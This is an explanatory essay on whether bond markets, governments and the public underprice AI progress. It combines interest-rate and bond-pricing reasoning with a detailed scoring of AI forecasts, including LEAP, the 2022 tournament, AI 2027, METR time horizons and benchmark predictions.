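# Whether markets, governments and the public underprice AI progress

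## What it means to underprice AI progress

Underpricing AI progress means giving fast progress in artificial intelligence less weight than the evidence supports. The term comes from finance, where an underpriced asset sells for less than it is worth, but people can make the same mistake in a growth forecast or a survey answer. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether investors, governments and the public are underpricing AI progress now. They disagree because the plans of AI companies are hard to reconcile with the interest rates on long-term debt.

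AI companies plan for radical change within a few years. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lets visitors explore its economists' model of the US economy. In the most extreme of the three scenarios described in Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026), output grows by 15% a year, which would double the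 economy in just under five years. Anthropic presents this as a scenario, not a forecast, but few companies in other industries publish anything like it.

Lenders accept returns similar to those of 25 years ago. On November 19, 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Selected Interest Rates* (2026), investors who lent to the US government for 30 years could get 3.24% a year on top of inflation. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) notes that the August auction of such debt produced the highest rate since the Treasury resumed selling it in 2010. But an auction in October 2001 produced 3.465%, and no explosion in economic growth followed. By the usual economic reasoning, lenders would demand much more than 3% if they expected AI to bring growth of 5% or 10% a year.

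News about AI affects interest rates through several steps. Researchers measure what a system can do, and forecasters use those measurements to predict what later systems will do. Economists, or investors themselves, use those predictions to estimate economic growth. Investors then use the growth estimates to decide what to pay for bonds and shares. If a price is wrong, better-informed traders can profit by betting against it, and enough of these bets will move the price. A failure at any step can leave AI progress underpriced, and it is hard to tell from the price alone which step failed.

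### AGI and transformative AI

Some of the disagreement over whether AI progress is underpriced comes from differing definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term roughly means AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work, but it has no universally accepted test. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that OpenAI's model Astra had achieved AGI. He had defined AGI in March as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). A stricter definition requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, turned that definition into ten tests, such as writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay and mastering a new video game within hours.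 Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that AGI has clearly not arrived by this standard, "even though the models are astounding".

Transformative AI is defined by its consequences. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, whose 2023 essay began much of the debate about AI and interest rates, use the term for AI that sets off a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. They include transitions that lead to human extinction as well as those that lead to abundance. For the good case, they use the researcher Tom Davidson's threshold of at least 30% economic growth a year. At 30%, an economy doubles in a little over two and a half years.

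AGI could arrive without transformative AI. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, AI outperforms people at nearly every knowledge-work task, which would satisfy many definitions of AGI. Yet growth reaches only half of Davidson's threshold. So a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no transformative AI by then may not disagree.

### Three gaps

"The world is underestimating AI" can mean that people misjudge what AI will be able to do (a capability gap), that they misjudge what it will do to the economy (a growth gap), or that prices fail to reflect what people believe (a pricing gap). Evidence for one of these gaps is often poor evidence for the others.

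Suppose an investor bet in the fall of 2025, when OpenAI announced its research-intern goal, that the company would miss it. By OpenAI's own measurements the investor lost, so there was a capability gap. But if the same investor expected the US economy to keep growing at about 2% a year, paid a price for bonds consistent with that rate, and the economy grew as expected, the mistake about AI made neither the growth forecast nor the bond price wrong. This can happen because what AI can do and how much people use it are separate. In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), Anton Korinek, who leads Anthropic's economic research on transformative AI, says that "if the AI can do amazing things but nobody uses it," it will have no economic impact.

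Anthropic's middle scenario illustrates a growth gap. In it, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, mostly on its own, and the economy grows at twice its normal rate even though companies do not yet use AI for everything it can do. An economist might foresee those abilities exactly and still forecast ordinary growth, perhaps because they believe companies take decades to reorganize around a new technology. If the scenario came true, the growth forecast would be too low, and a bond price based on it would be wrong even though it accurately reflected the economist's belief.

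A pricing gap can exist even when most investors' beliefs are correct. Suppose most investors correctly expect growth to double, but the main buyers of long-term bonds are pension funds whose rules require them to hold such bonds whatever they think of AI. The funds keep buying, so the price doesn't change to reflect what most investors expect.

Critics of the bond market do not always say whether they think interest rates fail to reflect traders' beliefs or the beliefs themselves are wrong. Halperin, who helped run a survey of groups ranging from the general public to AI researchers, told Roytburg that most respondents expect AI to add about half a percentage point to annual growth. If bond traders expect the same, then unremarkable interest rates reflect their beliefs quite accurately, and anyone who thinks the rates are too low disagrees with those beliefs. Errors can also cancel out.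 Someone who overestimates next year's models and underestimates how quickly companies will adopt them may forecast growth well by luck.

### Wrong forecasts and unreasonable ones

A claim that someone underpriced AI progress is about their judgment when they made a forecast or set a price, and later events are only indirect evidence for it. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance to an event that then happens has not necessarily made a mistake, since one in ten such events should happen. If the forecaster gives twenty events a 10% chance each, about two should happen. If twelve do, something was probably wrong with the forecaster's method.

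Even that inference needs care with AI, because it depends on the events being independent. One training method that works better than expected can bring a dozen milestones forward together, which makes the twelve surprises closer to one. Looking at what the forecaster could have known is often more informative. A forecast that ignored a published trend, or relied on test results a year out of date, was unreasonable when made, even if it came true.

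Investors' losses do not by themselves show that they misjudged AI. In March 2022, as Chow and colleagues note, investors were lending to the US government for 30 years at a real rate below zero. Rates have since risen by more than three percentage points, so those investors did badly. But inflation, central bank policy and government borrowing all changed in the same years, so an investor who was right about AI could have lost just as much.

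Markets, governments and the public can disagree with AI experts without being wrong. People who build AI systems know more than outsiders about what the next ones will do, but they don't necessarily know how an economy will absorb them. Many also chose the field because they expected a great deal from it. Some have money at stake. Marcus, for example, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. That suspicion fits Amodei's essay less well, since its main argument is that AI companies, including Anthropic, should slow down. A gap between experts and everyone else is evidence of underpricing if the experts have the better record on the question or can point to information that others have overlooked.

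### Bonds and real interest rates

A bond is a loan that the lender can resell. The borrower's payments are usually fixed at the start, so the bond's price has to change when investors want a different return. A bond that will pay $104 in a year yields 4% to someone who buys it for $100. If investors come to want more than 4%, nobody will pay $100 for it. At $99, it yields about 5.05%. With the payment fixed, a lower price means a higher yield, and vice versa. Dow Jones' *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026) records a day on which the price of the 30-year bond rose by about nine cents per $100 of face value and its yield fell by 0.6 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

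Most bonds pay a fixed number of dollars, so part of the yield only makes up for inflation. The real interest rate is the yield minus expected inflation. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) gives the example of a bond that yields 3% when investors expect 2% inflation, so its real yield is about 1%.

Expected inflation is difficult to observe, but the US Treasury also sells bonds that make the subtraction unnecessary, called Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS). Their principal, the sum the Treasury owes, rises and falls with the Consumer Price Index, so their yield is already a return above inflation. On November 19 the ordinary ten-year Treasury yielded 5.04% and the ten-year TIPS 2.88%. The difference of 2.16 points is only a rough measure of the inflation that investors expected over the decade, because the two kinds of bond also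 differ in other ways, such as how easily investors can sell them.

Small changes in yield can greatly change the price of a long-term bond. At a real yield of zero, a little above the level of March 2022, a government promise to make a single payment in 30 years worth $1,000 in today's purchasing power costs $1,000. The same promise costs $621 at 1.6%, the 30-year real rate at the end of 2022, and $384 at 3.24%, the rate in November 2026. Halperin told Roytburg that if AI company leaders were right about growth of 5% or 10% or more, real rates would be near 10%. At 10%, the promise would cost $57. If Halperin's reasoning is correct, investors who underprice AI are paying too much for long-term bonds.

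### When is a price wrong?

According to the efficient market hypothesis, prices already reflect the available information, so nobody can reliably beat the market by trading on public knowledge. This can be true even if most investors are unwise. A trader sure that real yields were about to reach 10% could borrow the bond in the last example, sell it for $384, and buy it back for $57 once yields had risen. Other traders with the same information would do the same, and their selling would push the price down well before any extra growth appeared. Chow and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a reasonable starting point. Real rates were about half their present level when they wrote, and they took this to mean that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors were making an enormous mistake from which others could profit.

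Another possibility is that the rule connecting AI to interest rates is wrong. Judging whether a price is wrong requires an estimate of the right price, which has to come from a model. If the market price differs from that estimate, either the price or the model could be wrong. Economists call this the joint hypothesis problem, because any test of whether a market is efficient also tests the model.

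Nvidia's shares fell by 2% on the first trading day after Huang's declaration. Roytburg points out that investors might have disbelieved Huang or already priced in AGI. Halperin adds that real AGI could lower the share price, because higher interest rates make future profits worth less today. The fall is compatible with all three explanations, so one can't learn anything from it without first knowing how AGI should affect Nvidia's shares.

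Halperin prefers real interest rates to share prices as a signal because they depend on fewer things, but they have the same problem. Analysts spent much of 2026 arguing about why Treasury yields were rising. *Why the surge in bond yields could be a positive* (Phillips, 2026) describes a common method, which splits the rise into changes in real yields and expected inflation, and attributes the real part to stronger expected growth. In the month to September 25, the five-year Treasury yield rose by 0.72 percentage points, of which real yields made up 0.66. By this method, stronger expected growth explained nearly all of the rise. In August, Jacob Manoukian, a strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank, had gone further and suggested that investors might be anticipating a productivity boom from AI (Yasmin, 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*).

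But real yields also rise when borrowers issue many more bonds, and the method cannot separate the two causes. Robertson reports that companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, more than double their total for all of 2025, while governments kept running large deficits. According to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026), strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expected growth, and named inflation and government deficits as the main causes. The role they give inflation seems to conflict with Phillips's figures, in which expected inflation hardly moved. Both accounts could be right if we also assume that inflation raised yields indirectly, by leading investors to expect the central bank to raise its own rates.

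In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, the economist Robin Brooks (2026) tested whether the AI boom was holding up bond yields. AI shares fell sharply in early November as investors worried about tighter rules for data centers. Brooks reasoned that yields should have dropped that week if the boom had been holding them up. They barely moved, so Brooks concluded that deficits were the better explanation. The test is evidence against the idea that borrowing by AI companies was the main cause. It is weaker evidence against the idea that investors expect AI to raise growth, because a bad week for data center permits may not change anyone's view of the economy in 2045.

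The joint hypothesis problem matters less when the discrepancy is large. In the simplest model that Chow and colleagues use, real rates would rise from 3% to 31% if investors were certain that growth would jump from 2% to 30%. The model could be wrong in many details and still leave a large gap between predicted and actual rates. But few investors are that certain. For someone who thinks transformative AI is merely possible within the life of a bond, the model predicts a rate much closer to today's, and whether the bond looks mispriced starts to depend on the model's details.

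## How AI forecasts have compared with results

Since 2022, most people who have made forecasts about AI for specific dates have expected too little progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and ranked the groups that made them. The general public and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts on mostly geopolitical and economic questions, missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Others who have scored AI forecasts mostly agree with Todd that the forecasts were too low. But they also record some that were accurate or too high, and most of the large misses concern test scores, mathematics or AI companies' revenue.

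### From the 2016 survey to the 2022 tournament

Forecasters do not seem to have underestimated AI progress a decade ago. In 2016 the research project AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with events several years later and judged them, on the whole, "just right". A 2021 analysis of 64 settled AI questions, which Open Philanthropy (2023) cites, found weak evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

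Then language models started to do well on exams. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) recounts an early contest to forecast AI scores on four tests. The most notable were MATH, a set of competition math problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. When the first forecasts came due in 2022, the actual scores were far into the upper tail of the forecasters' predictions.

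The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and subject experts, who could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, including four about AI test results. For those four, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual result.

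| What happened | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were much more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. One reason may be that the superforecasters were also more cautious about green technology, where caution proved right. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. The tournament therefore shows that the superforecasters' usual caution made their AI forecasts less accurate, not that they are bad at technology questions in general.

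A comparison group of educated members of the public scored at about the 3rd percentile of tournament participants. That score covers every topic, so it doesn't show how well the public forecast AI. Two mechanical rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend, did at least as well as individual superforecasters and experts. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events and slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules.

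### The expert panel

The institute now runs a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It collects forecasts from computer scientists, economists and other specialists (339 at the start), 60 superforecasters, and the general public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Some of its forecasts looked too low within weeks.

In late 2025 the panel forecast scores on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed on December 20.

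The forecasts were clearly too low, but I wouldn't put much weight on the apparent error of five years, because the hard set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the institute's post. On a set of that size, 14% is about two problems and 33% is five, so the forecasts missed by three problems. Todd gives a higher figure of 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight problems.

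The panel made a similar mistake about time horizons. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute asked how long the best horizon at 80% success would be by the end of the year. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd says AI reached that level in April, so some panelists may have been forecasting something that had already happened. Todd himself forecast about six hours by the end of the year, which still looked on track in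 October.

Superforecasters have not always predicted the slowest progress. In the same survey, they expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks at 80% success by 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public 2037. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) discusses a LEAP question about when AI would overtake superforecasters on ForecastBench, a running test of forecasting skill. Superforecasters again gave the earliest date, 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public 2033. By July 2026 the best AI systems had probably matched superforecasters but were not clearly ahead, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions.

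### A famous problem in mathematics

The forecast that missed by the most years was about mathematics. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a 2024 survey of people who had published at leading AI venues. Todd reports that their median date for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. The seven Millennium problems each carry a $1 million prize. In October 2026, Todd wrote that AI seemed to have solved one in September, although formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

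Other forecasters came closer, but few expected AI to solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, this soon. LEAP's experts gave a 10% chance of it by 2027, and Todd gave 7% by the end of that year. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, in a July 2025 forecast that Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

The 2054 figure is harder to defend than LEAP's 10%, but respondents may not have held it firmly. In the 2023 edition of the survey, the median date was 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for every occupation to become fully automatable, although the two descriptions mean nearly the same thing. Those answers are 69 years apart, so the exact date in any one answer deserves little trust. The survey is better evidence that most AI researchers did not think such a result was close.

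### Company leaders and AI 2027

Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders said would happen in six months happened in six to 18, so someone who grades strictly by the deadline will count many of their predictions as failures. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers what the site calls "the loudest public predictions about AI". By September it had settled five and marked one, the Olympiad gold medal, as a hit. The misses included three predictions by company leaders. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

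Five predictions are a small sample, and highly publicized predictions are probably bolder than most. A harder test will come soon, because Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* takes this to mean AI that could do virtually all AI research without human help, along with most scientific research that people can do remotely.

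*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has been checked against results more closely than any other forecast of fast AI progress. In it, AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027, and superintelligence follows. The scenario was never the group's median forecast. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) gives median dates from 2027 to 2032 for a "superhuman coder", depending on the method and the forecaster, and some of the 80% ranges extend past 2050.

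The project grades the scenario by its pace, where 100% means that events happen on the scenario's dates. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the pace for 2025 at about 65%. The project averaged over categories of prediction because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, the scenario predicted a top score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted.

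*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the group's estimate to between 70% and 90% in August 2026. The group's biggest error was to expect AI to rise among the public's concerns much faster than it did. The scenario had also predicted that China would merge its AI projects in mid-2026, but China had not done so.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up AI research by a factor of 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large had a chance of under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. The new estimate rests on METR's judgment that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The November result is therefore much less certain than a test score.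 The group expects very fast progress, but it has been surprised in both directions. It lengthened its forecasts during 2025, then shortened them in April 2026, when Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI coding had moved faster than they expected.

An older forecast of fast progress also has a mixed record. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. The other four are open or too early to grade.

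### Forecasts that came close

Some forecasters did well at predicting AI progress in 2025. The website AI Digest invited its readers to predict the state of AI at the end of that year, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | Starting level | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
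| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

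On two of the five tests the median was almost exactly right, and on one it was too high. The respondents were also fairly well calibrated. Their 80% ranges contained the result between 70% and 87% of the time on the five tests, though only 58% of the time for revenue. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, found worse calibration in a separate exercise, where respondents gave 90% ranges so narrow that at most half of them could contain the result, whatever it was.

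But the 421 respondents were not typical, since half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Timing also helped them, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and FrontierMath's top score jumped from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30% below the final result, and those made afterwards were about 10% above it.

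By contrast, Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025, forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. That was higher than most of the panel's forecasts, but lower than the 421 forecasters had expected for the end of 2025. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. So it was possible to make a good forecast for 2025 from public information, but many well-qualified people did not.

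Forecasting well one year has not guaranteed forecasting well the next. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third among the 421. Cotra published new predictions for 2026 in January, but by March 5 wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the ones about software engineering already felt much too conservative.

Outside the tests, forecasters most clearly underestimated revenue. This was partly because the starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the total was nearer $6.4 billion by the end of that year. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling from the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, but actual revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Forecasts for 2026 were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in revenue by the end of the year, but by Todd's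 count they had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* forecast only $38 billion for the leading company in September, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may instead be too high. If it covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, their revenue would have to grow 2.25-fold in about five months, a rate of roughly sevenfold a year.

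Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and none have appeared. The revenue figures are compatible with this. The US economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so $100 billion in revenue is about a third of 1% of it, and some of that revenue comes from other countries.

### What the misses have in common

Test scores are overrepresented in this record because forecasts of them are easy to check. Without them and the mathematics, the results are mixed. Forecasters were far too low on revenue and somewhat low on the share of work tasks that people do with AI's help. Todd puts that share at 5.7% at the end of 2025, against a typical forecast of 4%. OpenAI also raised its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological or chemical weapons. The 421 had given only a 30% chance of that happening. But they expected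 more public concern than there was, and forecasters were right about GDP and jobs. The record supports the claim that people underestimated what AI can do and what customers will pay for it, but not yet the claim that they underestimated its effect on the economy.

The errors are also not independent. If the four AI results in the 2022 tournament were unrelated, multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities would give a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, which would be very strong evidence of poor judgment. If one cause, such as better language models, drove all four, the joint chance could be as high as that of the least likely result, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. For the experts, the same two calculations give 1 in 500 and 1 in 12. The true joint chance is between these extremes, but probably closer to the second case, since three of the four results came from the same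 kind of model and two tested mathematics. The later misses add some evidence because forecasters had time to learn from the earlier ones, but these misses may also share a cause, the faster trend in AI progress that began in 2024.

When AI scores higher on tests than people forecast, whether that is a reason to expect AGI sooner depends on why they expected it late. People who thought scores would rise slowly have good reason to move their date earlier, but those who expected high scores and doubted that they would carry over to ordinary work have much less reason to. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away without expecting especially slow progress on benchmarks. Among the 421, those who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 predicted results on the research-related tests slightly less well than those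 who expected it later, but the difference could easily be chance.

AI's results in mathematics in 2026 are evidence against the doubters. Todd had expected AI to do worse on problems that need a new idea than on hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath. By October, AI had scored 94% on FrontierMath and solved hundreds of open problems, so any gap was small. But mathematics may be an unusually favorable case, because people can check a proof once they have it, while much ordinary work can't be checked this way.

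LEAP's members have changed their long-term views only a little. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them in mid-2025, and again in spring 2026, how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a ten-point scale of important technologies, on which electricity is an 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

The panel's views on overall progress are harder to interpret. Early reports said that experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. The institute had actually asked them to predict how the panel would later judge events, and it corrected the wording, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. An expert who was almost sure that progress would be moderate would still answer 25% if they expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues for asking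 directly about the probability of each scenario. The institute maintains that the problem does not affect its main findings.

Short-term accuracy has not settled long-term disagreements either. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions in the 2022 tournament and how dangerous they thought AI and other threats would be by 2100. A more direct test will come in 2030, when the tournament's question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists will be settled. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

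## Why forecasts of AI have been too slow

AI researchers' forecasts from 2016 turned out about right, and a few forecasts for 2025 were too high. People therefore don't always underestimate technology, and an explanation of why other AI forecasts have been too slow has to account for these forecasts too.

### Base rates and changing trends

Many good forecasters start with a base rate, or how often similar events have happened before. In 2022, a forecaster estimating whether AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad within three years might have counted how often AI had achieved comparable feats in that much time, then adjusted for the details. This method works well for most subjects, and similarly simple rules performed competitively in the 2022 tournament. But base rates reflect past conditions, so they are misleading when conditions change.

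Conditions in AI changed in 2024 with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early results on four measures of AI ability and checked how well the curves predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best predictor was a pair of separate trends, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

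The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, so companies can use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and is trained to favor the ones that score well. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check.

A forecaster who relied on data from before 2024 would have underestimated progress in mathematics and programming, by more each year. That fits many of the misses in 2025, but not those of 2022, when scores on the MATH and MMLU tests surprised forecasters two years before reasoning models existed. Relying on old base rates could explain the 2022 misses too if an earlier change in the trend caused them, but an explanation that needs a new change for each surprise is not very convincing. It also doesn't easily explain low forecasts from late 2025,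 when the faster trend was more than a year old.

Some forecasters knew about the faster trend and expected it to end. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether progress would continue at the new pace or return to the old one, which is why many of Todd's forecasts were about halfway between the two. There was good reason to expect a slowdown, because a company can easily multiply its spending on reinforcement learning by ten while that spending is a small part of its budget, but not once it is most of the budget. Expecting a return to the old trend explains moderate misses by people who followed AI closely, but not why AI researchers expected a famous open problem in mathematics to remain unsolved until about 2054, since even the old trend was not that slow.

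### Exponential growth bias

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how large something will become when it grows by a constant percentage. The psychologists William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria demonstrated it in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975). They showed people short series of numbers, or graphs of them, and asked them to guess a later value intuitively. In the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, each number is roughly 2.7 times the one before, and five steps later the value is about 22,000. In such tasks it was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to guess less than a tenth of the right answer. The errors were larger when growth was faster, and explaining exponential growth to the participants did not help. Wagenaar and H. Timmers reported in 1978 that giving people more data points did not help either.

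Exponential growth bias probably wasn't the main cause of the largest miss in the AI Digest survey, which was on AI companies' revenue. That revenue has grown several-fold a year, and the respondents who expected it to double or triple were thinking in multiples, as one should with exponential growth, but chose a multiple that was too small. The forecast also covered only one year, which leaves little time for compounding to matter. The bias better explains the errors of people who guess several years ahead without doing the arithmetic.

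### A worked example with time horizons

METR's time horizons show how much these mistakes matter. In March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about one hour at 50% success, and METR's original estimate was that horizons doubled every seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) instead gives four months as the original doubling time, which is closer to the pace since 2024. A forecaster could have extended the one-hour figure by 20 months in several ways:

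| Method | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Add half an hour every seven months, the latest gain at the old pace | 2.4 hours |
| Double every seven months | 7 hours |
| Take the midpoint of the two doubling trends, counted in doublings | 15 hours |
| Double every four months | 32 hours |

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours. A forecast based on linear instead of exponential growth would have been too low by a factor of 11. A forecast based on the old trend would have been too low by a factor of almost four, and a forecast midway between that trend and a faster one would have been too low by a factor of less than two.

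However, METR changed its tasks between the two dates. The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, as METR (2026) noted in its February progress report, so they could not have measured a 27-hour horizon well. The new set includes much longer tasks, and METR had to estimate how long some of them would take a person. Also, growth from one hour to 27 in 20 months means a doubling every 4.2 months, but Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months, which would have produced a 47-hour horizon. Progress may have sped up during the period, or the new tasks may give lower horizons than the old ones would have.

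These problems probably don't account for the whole gap between seven hours and 27. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The true figure could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours, still well above seven. If the same error affected the 2025 figure, it would not change the growth rate.

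A more serious objection is that time horizons may be a poor measure of ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projected horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's. A model with a projected horizon of 33 hours would therefore manage only one-hour tasks inside OpenAI. Part of the gap may come from the projections, which forecasters derived from the models' scores on a separate index of AI ability rather than from METR's tests. But OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied.

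METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. METR also found that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So a forecaster who expected slow progress on work that requires judgment may have been right, even if they badly underestimated METR's headline figure.

### Reading test scores on a straight line

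Test scores need different treatment from time horizons because they can't exceed 100%. Even so, equal gains in percentage points don't represent equal progress. A rise from 2% to 4% is the same "size" as a rise from 10% to 20%, but Todd admits to having treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%.

Log-odds can correct for this. The odds are the share of problems solved divided by the share unsolved, or p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. At low scores, doubling the score roughly doubles the odds. Near the top, halving the number of unsolved problems also roughly doubles the odds, so going from 90% to 95% counts as about the same progress as going from 2% to 4%. The model that Epoch AI used to combine several math tests gives some theoretical support for this measure. In that model, the log-odds that an AI solves a question depend on its ability minus the question's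 difficulty, so if ability rises steadily, the log-odds do too. This is only approximately true of a whole test, which mixes easy and hard questions.

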